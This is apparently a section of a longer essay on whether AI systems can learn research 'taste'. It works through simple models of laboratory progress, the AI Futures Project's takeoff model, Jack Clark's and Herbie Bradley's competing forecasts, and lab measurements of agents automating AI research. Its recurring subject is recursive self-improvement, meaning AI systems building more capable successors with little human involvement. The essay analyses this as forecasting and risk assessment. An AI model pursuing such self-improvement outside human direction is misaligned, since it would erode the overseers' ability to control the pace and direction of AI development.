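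Alexander wants more blind judging, as in drug trials. He imagines a visitor who is awed by a statue, learns from the placard that a man in Ohio mass-produced it in the 1990s, and then hears that the placard was a prank and Michelangelo made it. If the awe was real, he asks, why should the placard matter? Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is the kind of test he wants, but a blind test can't measure whatever depends on knowing who wrote a work and when.

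Frank Lantz replies that these things are part of art. His example is Paul Klee's picture *Angelus Novus*, which Walter Benjamin later described as the angel of history, blown backwards into the future while wreckage piles up before him. Many viewers now see that meaning in the picture, but nobody could have predicted this from the picture alone before Benjamin wrote about it. A work's long-run reception depends partly on how other people later interpret it, which limits how well even a perfect judge could forecast it.

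### Learning one critic's standard

Averaging causes trouble only when a model has to satisfy everyone at once. In the example with ornate, spare and comic prose, three separate reward models would give every rater their first choice. A model could likewise learn one demanding critic's standard, perhaps through the methods for learning one researcher's taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a single author, and readers preferred the results to passages by trained writers. But those models learned how an author writes, which is different from learning what the author would admire in other people's books.

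Published reviews could be used to test directly whether a model can learn a critic's judgement. Someone could train a model on a critic's reviews up to a certain year, then ask it to predict the critic's verdicts on later books. The underlying model would have to predate those later reviews. Comparing the trained model with a second one trained on many critics would show whether the first had learned anything specific to that critic. Fiction otherwise lacks a later event to check predictions against, but here the critic's own verdicts would show whether the predictions were right.

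Success would show that one person's taste is predictable, but Kant would still object that predicting the critic's verdict is not the same as judging the book to be good. The model might also fail on the books that matter most to the critic, if those books change the critic's standard. The choice of critic also affects what the model learns, since one trained on Tolstoy's verdicts would learn to dislike *Hamlet*, while one trained on Woolf's would learn to admire it.

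## What the claim implies for AI that does AI research

Judgement about AI research can be tested against firmer evidence than a critic's verdict, because a better training method eventually produces a better model. Good machine judgement might also have its largest effect in this field, since a model that chose research directions well could help to build its successor, which might choose better still. Researchers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. Its speed would depend on how much progress comes from judgement and how much from engineering and computing power.

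### The number of experiments and their value

In the simplest model, a laboratory's progress equals the number of experiments it runs multiplied by their average value. Engineers have to build each experiment and processors have to run it, so whichever is scarcer limits the number. Better judgement raises the average value.

Suppose a laboratory's engineers can build 100 experiments a month, its processors can run 200, and the average experiment is worth 1.

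| Change | Engineers can build | Processors can run | Average value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 |
| Twice the processors | 100 | 400 | 1 | 100 |
| Ten times the engineering | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Twice the average value | 100 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| Ten times the engineering and twice the average value | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 400 |

Extra processors don't help at first, because the engineers can't keep the existing ones busy. Once coding agents make engineering ten times as fast, the number of processors becomes the limit. Doubling the average value of an experiment then helps as much as doubling the number of processors, so better judgement can substitute for more compute.

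If the claim is false and only people can judge research, agents still double this laboratory's progress by doing the engineering. The gain may be smaller, because the same people must choose twice as many experiments. If they choose hastily and the average value of an experiment falls to 0.75, progress rises only to 150. If the claim is true for choosing experiments but people must still choose the problems, progress might reach 400. If models can also learn to choose problems, the average value could rise much further, because even very efficient experiments are worth little if the question is bad.

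Judgement can only select from ideas that somebody has had, which limits how much it can help. If a laboratory can try only one idea in ten, choosing well instead of at random can raise the average value of the ideas it tries at most tenfold, and only if the other nine are worthless. To improve further, it needs better ideas to choose from, which takes creativity.

Some computing is also unavoidable. Suppose a new model takes a year to develop, with six months of exploring methods and six months of full-size training. If better judgement halves the exploration, development takes nine months. Even perfect judgement would leave the six months of training, so it could at most double the speed.

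Learnable judgement would not guarantee runaway progress either. If the first generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, ten generations would take just under three years. But if the gain halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, research levels off at about 2.4 times its original speed, and ten generations take just over five years. The second case is plausible if good ideas get harder to find, as some economists think.

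### How the AI Futures Project models taste

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate version of this model. Coding labour and compute determine how many experiments a laboratory runs, and research taste determines how much it gains from each. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) describes the milestones, which run from the full automation of coding, through the automation of research taste, to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task). In that update, the group expected full coding automation three to five years later than in its previous model, partly because it assumed smaller gains in research speed along the way.

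The modellers base their estimate of taste on the spread among human researchers. They assume that a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies the gain by about 1.55, the cube root of 3.7. They extend the same scale to AI systems, so a system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, before a separate limit on taste slows the growth.

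One reader objected that nobody knows whether a researcher that far above the median could find ideas 50 times as good. The modellers had surveyed 12 people, whose answers suggested that a standard deviation makes about as much difference near the top of the human range as near the middle. They advised giving the survey little weight, and it can't support claims about systems beyond that range.

The same reader criticised the model for averaging the taste of a laboratory's researchers. With the spread above, the average in a laboratory of 1,000 people is about 1.1 times the median. The best person contributes only a third of one percent of the total, so replacing them with a median researcher would hardly change the average. But the best researchers often set the direction for everyone else. If one such person chose every experiment, the laboratory's taste would be 3.7 times the median instead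 of 1.1.

The forecast depends a good deal on how many of the choices the best person already makes. On the averaging assumption, an AI system that matched the best person and took over every choice would make research about 3.4 times as productive. If the best person already made every choice, the same system would add nothing until it surpassed them. Real laboratories fall in between, since a research director can't supervise every experiment.

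The modellers planned to replace the average but ran out of time. A more realistic version would also have to divide the compute among particular people and AI systems. Their model also left out the possibility that people and AI systems make different mistakes and so choose better together than either would alone.

### Clark's forecast and Bradley's reply

In May 2026 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, argued in his newsletter that AI already had most of what it would need to train a more powerful successor without human help. He put the chance of an AI system doing this at about 60% by the end of 2028, and 30% by 2027. He thought most AI research is "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as scaling up a method, debugging it and adjusting its parameters, and that models were already very good at it. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace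 the humans* summarises his case.

In an internal Anthropic test, models had to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 the average speedup was 52-fold. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, the best score reached 95.5%.

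These tests supply both the goal and the score, so they mainly provide evidence about engineering. Clark acknowledged that no AI system had produced an idea as important as the transformer. He saw hints of creativity in mathematics but left open whether AI systems can be creative.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley replied that the evidence also fits a less dramatic forecast. He expected models to take over much of the work of junior researchers within a few years, but not the parts that need taste and creativity. He granted that one can describe AI research as pure search and say that enough compute will make progress without taste. But he thought the search space was so large that creativity is a very powerful shortcut. He expected research to speed up only modestly if models lack creativity.

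Suppose one in 20 of a creative researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 2,000 of the ideas an uncreative system generates. The system needs 100 times as many experiments for each success. Even if it runs ten times as many experiments a month as the researcher, each success takes ten times as long. The laboratory would do better to let the researcher choose the ideas and use the system as an engineer, which is roughly the future Bradley described.

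His argument is compatible with the identity thesis, since a shortcut through a search space is still part of a search. But he doubted that current kinds of model would learn the shortcut. From his own research, he thought that people need creativity to pick a direction, imagine what might be possible, and work backwards to the steps that would get there. He thought the rarest ability was putting together "a coherent long-term research agenda" whose steps are each achievable.

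Bradley therefore expected researchers' jobs to change more than disappear. Language models have different strengths from people, so researchers would move to tasks where people keep an advantage, as software engineers were already moving from writing code to designing systems. He compared research to what economists call an O-ring process, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a process, one badly done step can spoil the whole product, so automating the other steps makes the remaining human step more valuable.

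In a follow-up, he predicted more specifically that models would be good at discoveries that combine distant fields, because they know many fields, whereas people tend to know one or two deeply. He expected more of these discoveries in the mathematical parts of AI research, such as the algorithms that update a network's weights, than in improving training data, which he thought still depended heavily on taste. TasteVal included choosing training data, but Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts was an average over all the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how well the model does that task.

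Clark answered that he was most uncertain about the difference between engineering and invention. Even if AI improved only at engineering, he expected large changes, including faster companies with fewer employees.

The size of the speedup depends partly on how researchers spend their time. If engineering takes up 80% of it and becomes instantaneous, research goes five times as fast. Another reader of Clark's essay guessed that the best researchers spend 80% of their time deciding what to do, in which case instantaneous engineering would make them only 1.25 times as fast.

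Clark's forecast moved in both directions during the year. After experts rejected the agents' papers in the shadow evaluations, he wrote in *Import AI 467* that current systems seemed to lack intuitive creativity, which could delay fully automated AI research. He recalled that Anthropic's agents had needed a person to supply promising directions in their experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one. In October he moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027, citing TasteVal and the year's results in mathematics, but he gave no new percentages.

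Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) objects that no model in TasteVal had to train a new AI system or decide how to modify itself.

A few days later, in a lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok, Clark said that mathematics and physics affect his view because breakthroughs at the frontier of science test creativity, and a system that is creative there will probably be creative in AI research too. His latest example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from the high eighties to 98% after it disputed some of the experts' answers and they found subtle errors in their own calculations.

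This is impressive, but physicists wrote the questions. Clark had observed in August that people might have set the direction in mathematics too, so his argument works only if skill at answering questions carries over to choosing them.

A direct test would be to give two teams the same compute and coding agents for six months, with people choosing the research directions in one team and a model choosing them in the other. Each team would then train a new model. If the second team's model were as good as the first team's, that would count against Bradley's forecast. It would also support Clark if AI systems originated methods that laboratories adopted as widely as the transformer. If agents did nearly all the coding but research stayed at perhaps one and a half times its old speed for years, that would support Bradley.

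### What the laboratories measure

Most of the available measurements come from the laboratories themselves, and outsiders can't check them. The most detailed are in the report OpenAI published in November 2026. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. The company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

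Success varied widely with the kind of work. Most of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary. Those for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an iXBT article.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
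| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of software engineering, which doesn't fit the simple view that AI masters engineering first and judgement last. It fits better with another of Bradley's points, that software engineering as a whole has a higher ceiling of skill and complexity than AI research. But the tasks in each category may differ in length, so the percentages don't rank the skills by difficulty.

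None of these rates measures the choice of a research direction. In September, OpenAI sorted its agents' work into phases of research, starting with choosing a direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were doing more work across the phases than in January, but that they still rarely did high-level planning.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after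 Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

This record is more relevant to Bradley's argument than success rates are, but it relies on memory, and people may be slow to credit a tool with an idea. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack research taste. One researcher thought they were still better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

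OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its people. If a team's progress were proportional to its compute, the first answer would imply that agents make the team about 1.4 times as productive (1 / 0.7). The same reasoning about people gives about 1.7. Progress is probably less than proportional to compute or staff, which would make both figures lower, and both rest on answers to a hypothetical question.

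Use of agents has grown much faster than that. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although more compute had also become available. Measured progress has so far sped up much less. By OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, and work that agents did in October may not affect a released model for months.

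OpenAI has nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In a smaller survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024.

Clark says Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Overall progress seems to have sped up much less. According to a summary by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, METR reported from inside the company and estimates that it is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.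 The amount of code written is a poor measure of useful engineering, but the simple model predicts a gap like this when something other than coding has come to limit progress.

METR's report was the largest single reason the AI Futures Project substantially changed its forecast. The project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over AI research, in 2027 unless laboratories deliberately slow down. One of them, Lifland, previously had a median of around 2030. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi agrees that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

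METR's estimate does not show whether the models' judgement has improved. In the example laboratory, faster engineering alone doubled progress, while the average value of an experiment stayed the same. Forecasts of a much larger acceleration will be right only if that value also rises or the supply of compute grows much faster.
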